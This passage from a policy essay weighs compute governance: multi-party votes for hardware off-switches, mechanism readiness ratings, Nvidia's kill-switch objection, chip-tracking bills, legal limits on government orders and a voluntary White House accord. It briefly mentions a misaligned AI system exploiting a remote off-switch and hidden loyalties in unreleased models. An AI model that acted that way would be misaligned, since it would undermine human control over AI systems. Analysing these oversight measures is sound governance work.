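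| One | 14% | 0.8% | 100% | 4% |
| Two | 0.7% | 10% | 10% | 36% |
| Three | 0.01% | 49% | 0.25% | 100% |

Buterin's plan corresponds to the top row, because any one body can stop the hardware by withholding its signature. It rarely fails to stop a danger, but one captured body could halt large-scale AI everywhere. The two-vote rule is the only one under which a single captured body can neither force a halt nor block one. Two captured bodies could do both, however, and three agencies that answer to the same president may in effect be a single body.

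Voting every week also creates more opportunities for error. If errors were independent from week to week, the two-vote rule would have about a 32% chance of causing at least one wrongful shutdown in a year. Real bodies would need to be much more reliable than those in this example.

Sastry and colleagues discuss a similar system for approving individual training runs and compare it with the locks on nuclear weapons that require more than one authorised person. They warn that it could give great power to anyone with a veto. The voters would also need enough information to judge each run, and some of that information would be commercially secret.

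### How close the designs are to use

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale, from deployable today to speculative. The table gives the ratings for the main proposals.

| Mechanism | Readiness in 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of data centres | Deployable | Needs many inspectors and can't be continuous |
| Location checks by signal delay | Near-term | Possible large-scale spoofing |
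| Attestation that regulators could rely on | Needs research and development | Large clusters, attackers with physical access |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Needs research and development | Physical security, unknown effect on speed |
| Hardware off-switches | Needs research and development | Years to design chips and replace old ones |
| Approval by several parties | Speculative | No prototype, no settled way to handle a party that doesn't respond |

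Buterin's pause would combine an off-switch with approval by several parties, so it is speculative too. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to reach enough chips. If work began at the end of 2026, enough chips would have them between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then chip manufacturing may be less concentrated, and the governments that could now require such chips may have lost the power to do so.

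These ratings mainly reflect whether engineers can build a mechanism and whether a chip's owner could defeat it. Even if a mechanism scores well on both, the government that operates it might still be able to abuse it easily.

### Nvidia's objection and the chip-location bills

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued against kill switches and back doors in chips in an August 2025 blog post. He wrote that they would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments, because nobody can ensure that only the right people use them. His example was the Clipper chip. The US government tried to use it in the 1990s to keep a way into encrypted phone calls, but researchers found flaws in it. He thought remote wiping of phones was a poor comparison, because owners choose and control that feature. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in opposing kill switches, since foreign customers may avoid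 chips that Washington can turn off. Days before the post, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over alleged back doors in its H20 chip.

Reber's objection is much stronger against remote off-switches than against checks that only report a location. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's representatives had acknowledged in technical discussions that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia has since announced it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are.

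Foster co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, which a House committee approved by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the committee's version doesn't force companies to install tracking technology or remote shut-off. It also lets the Commerce Department waive some requirements that might harm American competitiveness. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that Commerce would choose between on-site inspections and location signals. Rehman also objects that the bill calls for only "periodic" inspections, which could give smugglers time to move the chips.

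Without an off-switch, a captured Commerce Department could do less damage with this law. But the department would still have a good deal of discretion, and a waiver for competitiveness gives companies a reason to lobby it. Its powers could also grow, since the bill directs it to study further safeguards against theft and misuse, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

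The Senate's version of the annual defence bill includes the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more oversight of advanced chip exports. The administration had endorsed neither act by 11 November. Congressional oversight would make it harder for officials to sell permission to export, as they did with the H200. However, Lau and colleagues report that the latest draft of the AI Overwatch Act would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with regular review.

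Congress was still considering these measures on 3 December. That day, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted an advocate of AI safety rules who saw up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. The defence bill's future is uncertain because of disputes over military spending and Iran, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

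### Legal limits on the operator

The Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market without using any special hardware. Legal limits could restrict that kind of power much sooner than new chips could.

A narrow statute would name the harm that justifies an order and forbid officials from using the power to raise revenue, win trade concessions or punish speech. The opposite rulings on Anthropic's two supply-chain designations showed that the exact wording matters. An official can still describe a punishment as a security measure, so a court needs access to the evidence behind an order.

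Expiry dates make the government justify an order again or let it lapse. If the June order had expired after 14 days, Commerce would have had to defend it on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls. The 45-day limit in the FRONTIER Act would have made no difference, because the controls ended sooner. Renewal can also become routine, as it has for the national emergency over Iran, which American presidents have kept renewing since 1979.

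If the government published its orders, Congress and competitors could see whether it treated similar companies alike. The government could withhold the details of a dangerous flaw and still publish the order's legal basis, its end date and the name of the official responsible.

A court can approve an order in advance, as Anthropic's draft bill proposes, or review it later. Advance approval can prevent harm but may become a formality. For example, the American court that authorises foreign-intelligence surveillance usually hears only the government's side and has granted nearly all of the government's requests. Later review gives the company a proper hearing, but it may come months after its customers have left.

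One government can change or ignore any of these domestic limits, a weakness that international control would address. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. As Ansari notes, it works with the consent of member states and can't disable a nuclear facility remotely. Its inspectors warned the world about North Korea but couldn't stop the country from expelling them in 2002, announcing its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following year and testing a nuclear weapon in 2006.

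### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the process. The signatories say it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

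The accord is voluntary, and Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A company can therefore choose a lenient auditor. The accord gives a captured government almost no power to abuse, but it does little to protect the public from a company that ignores its promises.

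Earlier that month, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* had called for outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories. Amodei committed Anthropic to this, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could examine unreleased models, where a hidden loyalty or a dangerous lead would first appear. But evaluators who depend on the laboratory for access may hesitate to criticise it, and the laboratory can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement. Evaluators would be more independent if they had a legal right to report their concerns and if neither the laboratory nor the government could dismiss them at will.

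Congress may make some audits compulsory. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new draft of the FRONTIER Act would add audit and disclosure requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

### If someone seizes the switch

Decentralists raise a serious objection to all of these designs. Any switch that can stop a dangerous model can also stop a dissident's model, and the limits on its use last only while powerful people respect them. A determined government could arrest the people who hold the signing keys, replace the judges or order the chip designer to install new firmware. The government might even inherit a complete system from a predecessor that built it with good intentions.

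Hackers could also seize control of a compute oversight system. In November 2024, American authorities said that hackers linked to China had broken into telecommunications companies and copied information that police had requested under court orders. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk with remote off-switches and add that a misaligned AI system might exploit one. They think such switches may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

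Leaving out the switch, as decentralists prefer, is also a choice that may harm people. If contributors to a permissionless network discovered halfway through a training run that their model could design pathogens, some would leave, but nobody could stop the others from continuing. Most of the people the model might harm would never have agreed to that risk.

Design can also make a switch less useful to whoever seizes it. Under Buterin's all-or-nothing rule, a usurper who stopped his opponents' hardware would also stop his own, unless he had secretly kept some chips outside the system. A location check that could not disable chips would give him only their locations, though these could still help the police find the owners.

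Governments can already order companies to stop running the AI they host. Expiry dates, published orders and court review would restrict this power, while off-switches in hardware would extend it to privately owned machines and to other countries. Someone who fears capture more than catastrophe can consistently support the legal limits and oppose the hardware, while someone who expects AI that nobody can stop has reason to want both, with the legal limits in place before the hardware exists.
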